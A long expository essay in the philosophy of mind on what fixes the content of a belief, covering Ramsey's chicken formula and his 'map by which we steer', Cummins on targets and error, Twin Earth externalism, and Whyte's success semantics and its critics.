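# What fixes the content of a belief: Ramsey's maps, McGinn's models and the rival theories

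## What a theory of content has to explain

The content of a mental state is what the state is about, or how it represents the world as being. Someone who believes that London is crowded has a belief about London, and the belief is true if London is crowded and false if it isn't. Most things aren't about anything. An iceberg isn't, for example, though a belief can be about icebergs (Dennett and Haugeland, *Intentionality*, 1987). Philosophers call this feature of mental states intentionality. Franz Brentano revived the medieval term in the nineteenth century and argued that all mental phenomena have intentionality and that no physical phenomenon could. Most philosophers who work on content today hope he was wrong about physical phenomena, and look for ordinary facts about brains, behaviour, history or surroundings that would give a state its content.

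Theories of content disagree about which facts fix a belief's content. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey (1903–1930) described belief as a map by which we steer, which combines a structure (the map) with a use (the steering). Later theories tend to explain content mainly by one or the other, or by something else, such as the causes of the belief.

Aboutness is an odd relation, which is part of why the problem has lasted. Dennett and Haugeland describe three ways it differs from ordinary relations such as sitting. A person can want a two-ton diamond even though none exists, but can't sit on a chair that doesn't exist. A person can change chairs, but a belief about a frog can't become a belief about a house and remain the same belief. And if Jones is the Mad Strangler, anyone who sits next to Jones sits next to the Mad Strangler, but someone can believe that Jones is harmless without believing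 that the Mad Strangler is.

### Content, vehicle and target

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of a person who glimpses crumpled paper blowing in the wind and takes it for a cat slinking down the street. The *vehicle* is the brain state that does the representing, and its *content* is that there is a cat going down the street. The *truth condition* is the way the world must be for that content to be true, which here requires a cat. The *target* is what the state is supposed to represent on this occasion, in this case the paper. Since the paper is not a cat, the state is a *misrepresentation*, which means that it represents the world as being some way it is not.

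The notion of a target comes from Cummins's *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes* (1996), which illustrates it with a chess program. The program stores board positions in a matrix, with one cell for each square. While planning an endgame, it needs to represent the position that would follow a certain series of moves, but it mistakenly builds a matrix that represents a different position, a stalemate. It therefore evaluates the moves as leading to stalemate and rejects a move that it had no reason to reject. The target was the position after the moves, and the content was the stalemate position. Cummins concludes that "error lives in the gap between target and content", and that the gap exists only if the two can vary independently, because if either determined the other, they would always match.

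So there are three questions to ask about the glimpse of the paper:

- *Status*: what makes the brain state a representation at all?
- *Target*: what makes the paper, rather than the lamp post behind it, the thing that the state represents rightly or wrongly on this occasion?
- *Content*: what makes the state represent a cat, rather than a dog or a piece of paper?

The status question needs an answer because plenty of things carry information without representing in the full sense. Smoke means fire, in one use of "means", but smoke without fire doesn't misrepresent anything. Egan, in *How to think about mental content*, describes a robust notion of representation, which she finds in the philosopher Jerry Fodor, that allows a state to misrepresent. Cummins thinks targets depend on function. If a programmer names a variable CURRENT_POSITION and builds the rest of the program to look up the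 current position there, then the current position is the target of whatever value the variable takes, even a wrong one. Most of the literature is about the content question, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, in its 2022 revision, drops the target question altogether. That is a loss, because a theory can give the right content for a type of state without explaining why this paper, here, makes the person wrong.

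### Four candidate answers

One proposal explains content in terms of goals. Suppose the person wants to stroke the cat. The belief leads them to cross the road, and crossing achieves their goal only if there is a cat on the other side. On this proposal, that is why the belief is about a cat. The goals can be the agent's own, as they are here, or biological functions, the effects for which selection preserved some mechanism. A theory that uses the agent's own goals must also explain the content of desires rather than assume it, because the desire to stroke a cat is itself about cats.

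Other philosophers explain content by behavioural propensities, meaning what a believer tends to do and would do if things were different. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Representation*, Daniel Dennett holds that a system has beliefs if an observer can predict its behaviour by assuming that it is rational and crediting it with the beliefs and desires it ought to have in its surroundings, and that there is nothing more to having a belief. Dennett accepts that if two quite different assignments of beliefs explain someone's behaviour equally well, there is no fact of the matter about what the person believes, which many of his critics find hard to accept.

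A theory might also look to the causes and effects of the inner states themselves. The usual simple model is a thermometer. *Problems of representation II* (Ryder 2009) gives the example of an alcohol column that stands at 3.5 centimetres. The column carries the information that the air is at 10°C because its height guarantees that temperature or at least makes it probable. Perception may be a far more elaborate measurement of the same kind, and beliefs may get their content from the information it delivers. Or a belief's content may depend on the state's effects, such as whether it leads the person to infer that an animal is nearby, to slow down or to call out.

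The last candidate is structure. The matrix in Cummins's chess program has rows and columns whose order mirrors the order of squares on the board, and it seems able to represent a king's position correctly or incorrectly regardless of what caused it or how the program uses it. This idea descends from the view that thoughts resemble what they are about, which has serious problems. A portrait and its sitter resemble each other, yet the sitter does not represent the portrait. A mental image of a cat shows a particular colour and posture, while a thought about cats in general does not. Modern versions require only that relations among the parts of the vehicle match relations among the things represented. Cummins goes furthest, arguing that a theory can accommodate error only if a representation has its content intrinsically, independently of its use and causal role.

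Proponents often combine these ingredients. For example, a theory might hold that a state represents by its structure, but only if the organism has the function of exploiting that structure.

### Two senses of "causal"

The word "causal" has two senses in this debate. It can refer to a state's effects on further thought and behaviour, or to the state's causes in the world. In the case of the glimpse, paper in the wind caused the state. But the state had the effects that a real cat would have produced: a turn of the head, a slower step, and a thought about the neighbour's tabby, so nobody could work out from the effects alone that there was no cat.

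Confusing a belief's causes with its effects leads to bad arguments. On most views beliefs cause behaviour, but evidence for that is not evidence that beliefs represent their causes. In 1983 the philosopher Stephen Stich used this difference to argue against content in psychology. According to the entry on mental representation, he reasoned that a state's power to cause behaviour depends on its intrinsic make-up, while its content depends on outside factors such as its history and environment, so content can play no part in a causal science of behaviour. Stich later changed his mind on several of these issues, but his argument does keep causes and effects apart, and anyone who calls content "causal" should say which they mean. "Causal theory", in its usual sense, is about what brings a state about. Theories of functional role count both causes and effects, including those between mental states.

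### What counts as success

By 1992 philosophers had proposed many theories of content, but Stich complained in *What Is a Theory of Mental Representation?* that they had hardly discussed what question such a theory should answer. Still, three requirements recur.

A theory of content must allow for error. The crudest causal theory, on which a state represents whatever causes it, does not. Suppose someone glimpses paper blowing in the wind and takes it for a cat. Paper caused the state, so paper belongs in its content, which becomes something like "a cat or some paper in the wind". That makes the glimpse accurate. The theory turns every would-be mistake into a truth, as does any theory that lets a state's actual circumstances on each occasion fix its truth condition.

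The content must also be determinate. Whatever indicates a cat also indicates an animal, since every cat is one, yet the person took the thing for a cat. The causal chain raises a similar problem. In Ryder's example, the needle of a car's fuel gauge varies with the petrol in the tank but equally with the current in the wire that leads to the gauge. A visual state likewise varies with both the cat and the light that reaches the eye, and a theory has to explain why its content is the cat rather than the light. How much finer a theory's distinctions must be is disputed. Mann and Pain (2022), in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, find two separate criteria in one well-known attack on function-based theories: contents must be true or false, and they must be *intensional*, which means sensitive to how one thinks of an object, as when one thinks of the same man as Jones or as the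 Mad Strangler. Those theories usually aim to explain only truth conditions and reference. It seems fair to judge them first on that, and to treat the Strangler as a further problem that they may or may not solve.

Finally, the explanation must not appeal to meaning. Cummins holds this more for reasons of method than out of commitment to physics. "Represents" is a semantic word, so defining it with "refers" or "true" would be circular. Defining it with "believes" or "intends" is no better, because cognitive science uses representation to explain how creatures manage to believe and intend things. Stich thinks the demand for a naturalistic theory is misguided. He adds that it cannot be the only test, because one could give many conflicting naturalistic accounts of content.

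To guard against changing the subject, Ryder proposes that a theory of content should not imply that people are usually radically wrong about the contents of their own and others' thoughts. Without this constraint, someone could claim that every thought has the content that Bozo is a clown and dismiss all apparent counterexamples as errors.

### Original and derived content

The ban on appealing to meaning does not apply to every representation. An encyclopedia contains information only because people wrote it and use it to communicate, so one can explain the content of its sentences by citing what those people mean. Such content is *derived*. A state's content is *original* if the state has it without anyone interpreting the state or using it to communicate.

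Dennett and Haugeland's best example of derived content is a vending machine that goes into a certain state when it accepts an American quarter. If the machine is moved to Panama, where for years such machines could not physically distinguish the quarter-balboa from the quarter, a quarter-balboa puts it into the same state. There it should accept quarter-balboas, and accepting an American quarter is a mistake. Only the purpose for which people use the machine has changed. Chess computers are a harder case because they have internal states about board positions and, in a manner of speaking, a goal of winning, but on the common view their content is also derived. Cummins's program can therefore show how error works without settling whether any machine has content in its own right.

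Ryder gives the standard argument that some content must be original. If a thermometer's reading means 10°C only because someone reads it that way, the reader's thought must already have a content. If that thought also needed an interpreter, so would the interpreter's thought, and so on without end. Dennett rejects the conclusion, and he and Haugeland think the most promising approach is to deny that mental representations have original content. *Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006), a reply by Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa, argues that Dennett's arguments do not show that thoughts lack original content. The regress does seem to be a good reason to think that interpretation cannot be the source of all content. It gives no reason to think that original content can't be explained, because content that doesn't come from other content may still come from selection, causes or structure, as most of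 the theories try to show.

### Twin Earth

In *The meaning of 'meaning'*, Putnam (1975) gives a famous human counterpart to the vending machine in Panama. He imagines Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes and taps is another compound, XYZ, instead of H2O. XYZ tastes like water, quenches thirst and is called "water". In 1750 nobody on either planet can tell the two liquids apart. Oscar1 lives on Earth, and Oscar2, his exact duplicate in appearance, feelings and interior monologue, lives on Twin Earth. Putnam argues that Oscar1's word "water" nevertheless applies to H2O and Oscar2's to XYZ, because speakers use the word for whatever is the same liquid as the samples around them, and it may take science a long time to find out what that is. He concludes that "'meanings' just ain't in the head", since the Oscars' inner states do not settle what their words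 apply to.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language*, Colin McGinn and Tyler Burge soon pointed out that Putnam's conclusion about words also applies to thoughts, so the Oscars have different beliefs. Burge added a case in which only the linguistic community differs. A patient believes that he has arthritis in his thigh, which is false because arthritis affects only joints. His physical duplicate grows up where "arthritis" covers muscles too, and has a different belief. *Externalism*, the view that content depends partly on things outside the thinker's body, is now the more popular position, but it rests heavily on intuitions about such cases that not everyone shares. Eddy Zemach doubted that pointing at a lake in 1750 could have singled out H2O, and Tim Crane argued that Burge's two patients have the same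 contents because they have the same dispositions.

If externalism is right, it raises difficulties for three of the four candidates. The Oscars' brains have the same structure, so structure inside the head cannot fix content by itself. Their behavioural propensities are also the same, at least when described as movements. One can also say that one Oscar tends to drink H2O and the other XYZ, but this description already brings in their surroundings. Appealing to goals does not help if the desire for water differs between the Oscars just as the belief does, though appealing to a function that depends on history might. The causes of their states do differ, so causal theories can easily accommodate the case.

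The effects, by contrast, are alike, and this gives internalists their best reply. Fodor and McGinn both objected that psychologists would explain the Oscars' behaviour in the same way, from local causes, so a difference in what distant lakes contain seems to explain nothing about what either Oscar does. Externalists answer that local causes can help explain behaviour while relations to the surroundings still determine which belief someone has.

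## Ramsey on belief as a map by which we steer

Frank Ramsey tied what people believe to what they do about half a century before the debate over Oscar and his twin on Twin Earth. He never published a theory of content. His friend R. B. Braithwaite, who edited Ramsey's posthumous *The Foundations of Mathematics* (1931), describes an unfinished treatise on logic that would have treated truth and knowledge as natural phenomena for psychology to explain. Ramsey was deeply dissatisfied with the draft, and he died at 26. His surviving work on content is in papers mainly about the logic of judgment, probability and the laws of nature.

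### From truth to judgment

Ramsey's fullest published account of belief is his half of a symposium, Ramsey and Moore (1927), *Facts and Propositions*. He starts with someone who judges that Caesar was murdered. The judgment involves mental factors, such as the words or images in the person's mind, and objective factors, such as Caesar and murder. Ramsey wants to know what these factors are and how the mental ones are related to the objective ones.

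Bertrand Russell once held that the objective side of a belief is a single thing, a proposition. He gave this up because the world would then have to contain objective falsehoods, such as that Caesar died in his bed. Ramsey rejects the alternative view that the object is a fact, which true beliefs point towards and false ones point away from. Suppose I say that a man across the room sees that the knife is to the left of the book, when it is really to the right. My statement is false, but it means just what it would mean if it were true. So the words "that the knife is to the left of the book" can't be the name of a fact, because there is no such fact. They don't describe an event either. Caesar's death and his murder were one event, yet someone can know that he died without knowing that anyone murdered him. Ramsey therefore accepts Russell's later view that a judgment relates the mind to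 several things at once, but he complains that Russell left this relation unexplained.

Ramsey thinks that truth adds no further problem, "merely a linguistic muddle". "It is true that Caesar was murdered" means the same as "Caesar was murdered". The word "true" is harder to remove from "he is always right", which doesn't specify the propositions. Ramsey paraphrases this as "for all *p*, if he asserts *p*, then *p*". We feel that English needs "is true" at the end only because we forget that *p* stands for a whole sentence and already contains a verb. To make this plain, he pretends that every proposition has the form *aRb*, meaning that *a* stands in the relation *R* to *b*. Then "he is always right" becomes "for all *a*, *R* and *b*, if he asserts that *aRb*, then *aRb*". This removes the word "true" and leaves "he asserts that *aRb*" as the difficult part.

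If we knew what makes a judgment the judgment that *aRb*, we would also know when it is true, namely if *aRb*. For Ramsey, adding that it then corresponds to a fact only repeats the point at greater length. The remaining question is what fixes a belief's truth condition, which is the question of content. Misak, in *Ramsey on Candidates for Truth*, points out that many philosophers have remembered only half of this view and credited Ramsey with the redundancy theory, on which we could do without the concept of truth. She finds the other half, the serious problem about assertion and belief, already in a paper he read to a Cambridge club in 1921, when he was eighteen.

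### The chicken and the caterpillars

The word "belief" is ambiguous, and Ramsey first considers a sense in which a chicken can believe that a certain sort of caterpillar is poisonous. This need only mean that the chicken won't eat such caterpillars because of unpleasant experiences with them. The mental factors here are parts of the chicken's behaviour. Ramsey thinks the pragmatists might well be right that what connects this behaviour with poison is that it is useful if, and only if, the caterpillars really are poisonous. More generally, a belief that *p*, in this sense, is "any actions for whose utility *p* is a necessary and sufficient condition", and it is true if the actions are useful.

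The formula requires the poison to be both necessary and sufficient for the behaviour to be useful. It is sufficient because avoiding poisonous caterpillars saves the chicken from illness, and necessary because avoiding harmless ones only makes it miss a meal. But if the farmer scatters so much corn that a chicken does better to ignore all caterpillars, avoiding them is useful whether or not they are poisonous, and the formula no longer yields a belief about poison.

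The formula also allows for false beliefs. A chicken that fell ill after eating one sort of caterpillar may refuse a harmless lookalike. The lookalike caused the refusal, but the belief's truth condition doesn't include it, because that condition depends on when refusing would be useful. Refusing the lookalike isn't useful, so the belief is false. The formula therefore avoids the crudest causal theory's problem with the blowing paper.

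An obvious objection to equating true beliefs with useful ones is that false beliefs can be comforting or profitable. Ramsey partly answers it in a short footnote. He takes "it is useful to believe that *aRb*" to mean that it is useful to do things which are useful if, and only if, *aRb*. Doing those things is useful exactly when *aRb*, so the whole statement is equivalent to *aRb*. A false belief therefore cannot count as useful in this sense.

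The equivalence holds only if nothing else makes the behaviour useful. If a fox is waiting in the cabbages where the harmless caterpillars live, a chicken that avoids the caterpillars also avoids the fox, so its behaviour is useful even though its belief is false. Anyone who wants to keep the formula must exclude this sort of luck, and Ramsey doesn't say how. He doesn't deal with indeterminacy either. If the caterpillars that are poisonous to chickens are exactly those that contain a certain toxin, the presence of the toxin is also necessary and sufficient for the behaviour to be useful. The formula gives no reason to prefer "poisonous" to "contains the toxin" as the content of the belief. Ramsey did warn that an exact analysis of the relation between the behaviour and the poison would be very difficult. Success semantics, the theory that a belief's truth condition is the condition under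 which actions based on it succeed, grew out of later attempts to provide that analysis.

### Beliefs in words

After stating the formula, Ramsey sets it aside. He says he doesn't want to belittle the chicken's kind of belief, but his subject is belief that a thinker expresses in words, or perhaps images or other symbols, and consciously asserts or denies. He takes the mental factors of such a belief to be the words, spoken or imagined, together with a feeling of belief or disbelief, though he lets the reader substitute another word for "feeling".

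The simplest sentences consist of names, and each name means an object. Ramsey doesn't try to explain what this meaning consists in. He compares the question to asking about the atoms of chessmen, which would teach nobody anything about chess. "Brutus killed Caesar" and "Caesar killed Brutus" contain the same words but express different beliefs. Ramsey explains this by saying that the name of a relation is the relation we set up between two names by writing them on either side of a word like "killed", rather than the word itself. So the content of a simple belief expressed in words depends on what the names mean and on the structure of the sentence, not on utility.

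He then asks how words such as "not" and "or" get their meaning. He argues that "not" can't be a name. If it named something, "not-not-*p*" would be about that thing and so would differ in meaning from "*p*", but the two state the same thing. He suggests that we could instead deny a sentence by writing it upside down. Denying it twice would then restore the original sentence, and nobody would suppose that the denial had introduced a new object.

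Ramsey's own account begins with belief and disbelief, two opposed feelings towards the same sentence. People need the word "not" to tell one another about their disbelief, and by association it enters their private thinking too. A person may then feel disbelief towards "it is raining" at one time and belief towards "it is not raining" at another. Ramsey thinks the central difficulty of the subject is to explain what it means to say that these come to the same thing. He answers that the two states share many of their causes and many of their effects, and that we would expect the same kind of behaviour whichever occurred. No single action goes with a belief, since it may lead to no action except in special circumstances. Ramsey therefore speaks of a belief's "causal properties", and he thinks the importance of beliefs lies in these, "their causes and more especially their effects".

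To see how "or" works, let *p* be "there is milk in the kitchen" and *q* be "there is milk in the cellar". Each can be true or false, which makes four possibilities. The table marks each possibility "open" if the believer allows it and "out" if the believer rejects it.

| Kitchen | Cellar | not-*p* | *p* and *q* | *p* or *q* | *p* or not-*p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| milk | milk | out | open | open | open |
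| milk | no milk | out | out | open | open |
| no milk | milk | open | out | open | open |
| no milk | no milk | open | out | out | open |

"Not" swaps the possibilities left open with those ruled out. "And" leaves a possibility open only if both sentences do. We can define "or" using these two, because "*p* or *q*" denies that *p* and *q* are both false. Someone who believes "*p* or *q*" may have no opinion about the kitchen or about the cellar, but has ruled out the last row. Ramsey says that, very roughly, such a person will act in disregard of the possibilities ruled out, though he admits that he doesn't know how to explain this accurately. Here, the person might look in both places and not bother going to the shop.

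A set of *n* simple sentences gives 2ⁿ possibilities, and each attitude corresponds to the set of possibilities it leaves open. Two sentences give four possibilities and so sixteen sets. The set of all four corresponds to a tautology, which expresses no belief, and the empty set corresponds to a contradiction, which nobody can believe. That leaves fourteen things to believe about the milk. The scheme also explains why some inferences are safe. For example, "*p* or *q*" follows from "*p* and *q*" because the one possibility that the premise leaves open is among the three that the conclusion leaves open, so the conclusion is already contained in the premise.

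Most of this logic comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frank Ramsey*, Ramsey spent a fortnight near Vienna in September 1923 working through the *Tractatus* with Wittgenstein. Ramsey claims as his own only the suggestion that what counts as a simple sentence may depend on the language, and the parts with a "pragmatist tendency", which he thinks fill a gap in Wittgenstein's system. He doesn't spell out the gap, but it may be that the table shows which possibilities a sentence leaves open without explaining what it is for a person to leave them open. Ramsey's answer is that the person's state has certain causes and effects.

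### The traveller at the crossroads

People also believe things more or less strongly, and in *Truth and Probability* (1926) Ramsey needed a way to measure such partial belief. He rejects the idea that strong beliefs come with strong feelings, since we have hardly any feeling about the things we take most for granted. He proposes instead that the degree of a belief is, roughly, how far we are prepared to act on it. Russell had objected that many beliefs never lead to action. Ramsey replies that he is measuring a disposition to act. A lump of arsenic is poisonous even if it never kills anyone, because it would kill anyone who ate it. In the same way, Ramsey rarely thinks about the earth being round, but the belief would guide him whenever it mattered.

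To measure how strongly someone believes something, Ramsey assumed that people act in the way they think most likely to get them what they want. He knew that psychologists had discarded this theory, but thought it close enough to the truth to be useful, like Newtonian mechanics.

Ramsey's example is a traveller at a crossroads who thinks, but isn't sure, that one of two roads is the right one. She sets off along it and sees someone across the fields whom she could ask. The question is how far out of her way she would go to ask. Suppose that arriving at the right place is worth 10 units to her, arriving at the wrong place is worth 2, and every 200 yards out of her way reduces the value of her trip by 1 unit. If 400 yards is the farthest she would go, asking at that distance reduces the value by 2 units.

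Ramsey imagines her facing the same choice many times. Say that she faces it four times and is on the right road in three of them. If she never asks, she gets 10 three times and 2 once, which makes 32. If she always asks, she always arrives at the right place but pays 2 units each time, which makes 4 × 8, again 32. So 400 yards is the distance at which asking just breaks even for someone who believes to degree ¾ that she is on the right road. Ramsey's general formula is

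*p* = 1 − *f*(*d*) / (*r* − *w*)

where *p* is the degree of belief, *d* is the greatest distance that she would go, *f*(*d*) is what going that far costs her, and *r* and *w* are the values of the right and wrong destinations. Here *p* is 1 − 2/8, or ¾. If she would go only 80 yards, her degree of belief is 0.95. If she would go 800 yards, it is ½, and she might as well have tossed a coin at the crossroads. The calculation assumes that the person in the field knows the way.

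An observer has to know what she wants before her walk can show how strongly she believes something. If the right destination were worth 18 units to her, the same 400 yards would show a degree of belief of 1 − 2/16, or 0.875. Bets, the traditional measure, have the same problem, because an extra pound means less to a rich person and some people enjoy gambling.

Ramsey therefore tries to derive both beliefs and desires from preferences. He begins with a proposition whose truth doesn't matter to the person in itself, such as that a coin will land heads. Suppose she prefers one prize to another, but doesn't mind which of the two she gets for heads and which for tails. Then she believes to degree ½ that the coin will land heads. Ramsey can now use the coin to compare differences in value. Take four outcomes, A, B, C and D. If she is indifferent between "A if heads, D if tails" and "B if heads,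 C if tails", then the step from B up to A is worth as much to her as the step from D up to C. Such comparisons give a numerical scale of value.

With that scale, he can measure her belief in any proposition by finding a sure outcome that she values exactly as much as a gamble on the proposition. If the sure outcome is worth *s*, and the gamble yields *r* if the proposition is true and *w* if it is false, her degree of belief is (*s* − *w*) / (*r* − *w*). In the crossroads example, asking at 400 yards gives her a sure 8 units, so her degree of belief is (8 − 2) / (10 − 2), which is again ¾.

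This method measures how strongly someone believes a proposition, but it takes for granted which proposition that is, so it would not explain why the traveller's belief is about a road. Whoever offers the gamble has to state its conditions, and the person has to understand them. Ramsey notes that he is assuming Wittgenstein's theory of propositions, though he thinks another would probably do.

### The map

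The sentence about the map comes from *General Propositions and Causality* (Ramsey, 1929), a manuscript about a different question: what we believe when we believe that all men are mortal, or that arsenic is poisonous. In 1927 Ramsey had followed Wittgenstein and treated "all men are mortal" as a long "and" sentence: this man is mortal, and that one is, and so on for everyone. Someone might object that a man I have never heard of can't be part of what I mean. At the time, Ramsey replied that anyone who said "*he* isn't mortal" about that man would be contradicting me.

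By 1929 Ramsey had changed his mind. Nobody can write out an infinite conjunction or hold one in mind. As Misak quotes him, "what we can't say we can't say, and we can't whistle it either". He also thought that such a generalisation always goes beyond anything we know or want to know. Here he says that a belief of the primary sort is "a map of neighbouring space by which we steer". It remains a map however much detail we add, but it stops being one if we claim to extend it to infinity, because we couldn't take it in or steer by it. Our journey would be over before we needed the distant parts.

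Ramsey describes belief as a map by which we steer to explain why unrestricted generalisations don't belong with beliefs of the primary sort, not to define all belief. He takes these generalisations to be rules for judging, of the form "if I meet an F, I shall regard it as a G". Someone who accepts that arsenic is poisonous has a habit of this kind. When she finds a jar of arsenic in the shed, the habit leads her to believe that the jar is dangerous, and that belief becomes part of her map.

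This contrast is easy to miss when the phrase appears by itself. *The Next Swan*, an online essay, uses the phrase for beliefs that people consciously hold and express in words or images, as opposed to an animal's habit of avoiding harmful food. But "all men are mortal" is also expressed in words, and Ramsey's point is that it isn't a map. Ramsey draws the distinction between beliefs expressed in words and beliefs that aren't in the 1927 paper, and the map sentence doesn't settle whether the chicken has a map.

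Teichmann (2014), in *Ryle on hypotheticals*, thinks people can disagree about a generalisation even if it is a rule, as Ramsey held, because someone who regards each new F as a G and someone who regards it as a non-G can find out which of them is right. Misak adds that Ramsey judges such rules by how well they let us meet the future. Ramsey allowed that many sentences express cognitive attitudes without being propositions, so a rule can be right in a broader sense than a proposition can.

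Ramsey's map sentence contains little theory. The word "steer" ties belief to use, and "neighbouring" limits belief to what a traveller might need. Ramsey doesn't explain how a map's layout gives it content. Later writers, including David Armstrong, developed the comparison further.

### How much of a theory did Ramsey have?

Philosophers disagree about how much to build on these ideas. Some treat the chicken formula as the start of a general theory of content. The essays in *Ramsey's Legacy*, as listed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, include Jérôme Dokic and Pascal Engel's "Ramsey's Principle sustained" and Simon Blackburn's "Success semantics". On Misak's reading, Ramsey regards belief in general as a habit of action, which we assess by how far it succeeds, and this is what allows us to apply "true" to conditionals, inductive conclusions and perhaps ethical judgments.

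The texts only partly support the ambitious reading. Ramsey says merely that the pragmatist view "might well be held" about the chicken's kind of belief. When he turns to worded beliefs, he asks why anyone should want to believe that *aRb* when *aRb*, and answers that the effects are "more often satisfactory" than those of disbelief. This connection between truth and utility is much weaker than the formula's, which never allows one without the other. Here a true belief can sometimes turn out badly, and success is a reason to want true beliefs rather than what fixes their truth conditions. At the end of the paper he defines pragmatism as the view that a sentence's meaning depends on the actions to which asserting it would lead, or more vaguely on its possible causes and effects. He adds: "Of this I feel certain, but of nothing more definite." It seems best to read the formula as a proposal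 about simple creatures that he hoped might extend further, and to attribute the extension to later philosophers.

The formula makes the content of the chicken's belief depend on a disposition together with a goal or need, but not on what caused the behaviour. A chick that hatches with the same aversion, and has never had a bad experience with a caterpillar, has the same belief, so the causes make no difference. A chicken that eagerly eats the caterpillars has the opposite belief, because its behaviour is useful only if they are harmless, so the disposition does matter. Goals or needs matter too, as a bird that avoids the caterpillars but is immune to the poison shows. Avoiding them does it no good even when they are poisonous, so its behaviour isn't a belief that they are. This bird has the same disposition as the chicken and may have acquired it in the same way, and the two differ only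 in what is good for them.

For beliefs expressed in words, Ramsey again takes causes into account. Two states express the same attitude only if they share many causes as well as many effects, which is closer to a theory of functional role than to the chicken formula. But the causal properties must also have some connection with *a*, *R* and *b* themselves, and Ramsey relies on names to provide it. He allows that the relation between a name and its object may be far more complicated than it looks, but he doesn't analyse it.

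## Content as the condition under which actions succeed

Ramsey applied his formula only to the chicken's kind of belief. In "Success Semantics" (1990), J. T. Whyte extended it to all beliefs and replaced useful actions with actions that fulfil the agent's desires. On the resulting principle, which Nanay (2012) sets out in *Success semantics*, a belief's truth condition is whatever would ensure that an action fulfils the desire behind it, for any desire that could combine with the belief to produce an action.

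The principle doesn't define truth, so anyone who accepts it can also accept Ramsey's account of the word "true".

### A trip to the fridge

Suppose Anna wants a beer and has a belief, B, that leads her to go to the fridge. We can't assume we know what B is about, since we are supposed to use the principle to find that out. To find B's truth condition, we keep B fixed, vary Anna's desires, and ask what would have to be true for each resulting action to succeed.

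| What Anna wants | What she does | What else she relies on |
|---|---|---|
| to drink a beer | takes a bottle from the fridge and drinks it | the beer is fit to drink |
| to kill the slugs in her garden | takes a bottle from the fridge and fills a slug trap | slugs will come to the trap |
| her brother to have a beer while she is out | leaves a note sending him to the fridge | he will read the note |

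The first action succeeds if there is drinkable beer in the fridge. From this row alone, B could be the belief that there is drinkable beer in the fridge. But stale beer is good enough for slugs, so the second action can succeed without drinkable beer. A garden without slugs would make the second action fail, but not the first. All three actions succeed only if there is beer in the fridge, so that is B's truth condition. *Ramsey's Principle Re-Situated* (Dokic and Engel 2004) describes a truth condition in this way, as what stays the same whatever goal the agent pursues. The results of her actions, by contrast, change with her desires.

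Taken literally, Whyte's principle is too strong. Anna's actions also rely on other beliefs, and if one of those is false, an action can fail even if B is true. Simon Blackburn complains that there may be "an indefinite amount of rubbish in her head" that could misdirect what she does. The standard reply, as Nanay explains it, is to treat the actions as simultaneous equations. The first action's success depends on B and a belief about freshness, and the second's depends on B and a belief about slugs. The belief about freshness also helps to cause other actions, such as serving the beer to guests. With enough such equations, we can work out what each belief contributes.

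Dokic and Engel restrict the principle to full beliefs. Someone who half believes that it will rain tomorrow, and doesn't want to risk a wet picnic, may stay at home, but a half-belief doesn't guarantee that the action will succeed. Dokic and Engel think we should first identify a belief's content by asking which actions it would lead to if held fully, and then measure its strength. This would fill the gap in Ramsey's treatment of the traveller at the crossroads, where he took the content of her belief for granted.

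### Where desires get their content

In the table, we assume that Anna wants a beer or wants to be rid of slugs. Those desires have content, just as B does, and that content also needs explaining. We could work out what she wants from what she believes, since a desire's fulfilment condition is what the actions it causes would bring about if the beliefs behind them were true. But then we need the content of her beliefs to find the content of her desires, and vice versa.

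Whyte tried to break this circle in 1991 with an account of what he called basic desires. Chandler (2006), in *Whyte on desire fulfilment conditions*, reconstructs the account as follows. A desire D is a desire for G if and only if:

1. D causes some action, the action brings about G, and G makes D go away.
2. D's going away in this manner makes D more likely to cause the same action in future.

Suppose Anna is in a state that sends her to the fridge, where she gets a beer. The state then goes away, and the next time she is in it she is more likely to go to the fridge. On this account, these two effects make the state a desire for beer. The account isn't circular, because neither effect is described in terms of what the state is about.

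The second condition deals with a problem for Bertrand Russell's earlier theory, which relied only on what makes a desire go away. Sour milk can end a desire for food, and a lifetime of failure can end an ambition, but nobody wanted the sour milk or the failure. Whyte can explain why the sour milk doesn't count as what was wanted, because people who lose their appetite to it don't look for more the next time they are hungry.

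The account has more trouble with things the agent can't tell apart. Suppose someone has filled Anna's fridge with alcohol-free beer that tastes to her just like the real thing. Drinking it makes her desire go away and makes her more likely to return to the fridge. On Whyte's account so far, alcohol-free beer is among the things she wanted, even if she would be annoyed to learn what she had drunk. The account then also gives the wrong result for B. If alcohol-free beer fulfils the desire, B is true even when the fridge contains only alcohol-free beer, so Anna hasn't made an error.

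Whyte saw this problem and added that the two conditions must continue to hold however much the agent's perception improves. If Anna could taste alcohol, the substitute would no longer satisfy her. Anandi Hattiangadi objected that we can't decide what counts as an improvement without assuming something about what the agent wants. We could in fact define an improvement neutrally, as an ability to tell more things apart. But if Anna's palate improved in that way, she might also taste which brewery made the beer, and then enjoy only one brand. It doesn't follow that she wants only that brand now. To explain why tasting the alcohol matters here and tasting the brewery doesn't, we would have to know already that she wants beer of any brand.

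Whyte's two conditions also leave the content of a desire indeterminate. Between Anna's trip and the end of her desire, she picks up the bottle, swallows the beer, absorbs the alcohol and starts to relax. Each of these events helps to end the desire and to reinforce the trip, so the conditions don't determine which of them she wanted. This is the same problem as with the fuel gauge, but it concerns the effects of a state rather than its causes.

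Some desires can't be basic. A desire to be cremated, or for one's distant descendants to prosper, doesn't lead to an experience that teaches the person to act the same way again. Whyte proposes to start with the basic desires, use them to find the truth conditions of the beliefs that combine with them, and then use those beliefs to find the content of the remaining desires.

Chandler argues that the second stage can't work. Whyte's principle defines a belief's truth condition by *any* desire with which the belief could combine, so we can't apply it until we know the content of all those desires, including the ones we hoped to work out later. If the belief combines only with desires whose content we already know, it can't help us work out the content of any others. In the table, for example, Anna's desire to drink a beer left open whether B was about beer or drinkable beer, and only the desire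 to kill slugs settled it.

Whyte could perhaps reply that we should work out the contents of all the beliefs and desires together rather than in stages, holding those of the basic desires fixed. Chandler's argument doesn't rule this out, but Whyte would then need some reason to think that only one assignment of contents would fit. Chandler also doubts the principle that Whyte uses for the remaining desires, because true beliefs can guarantee results that the agent doesn't care about. For example, whenever Anna succeeds in drinking a beer, there is one beer fewer in the world, but that isn't part of what she wants.

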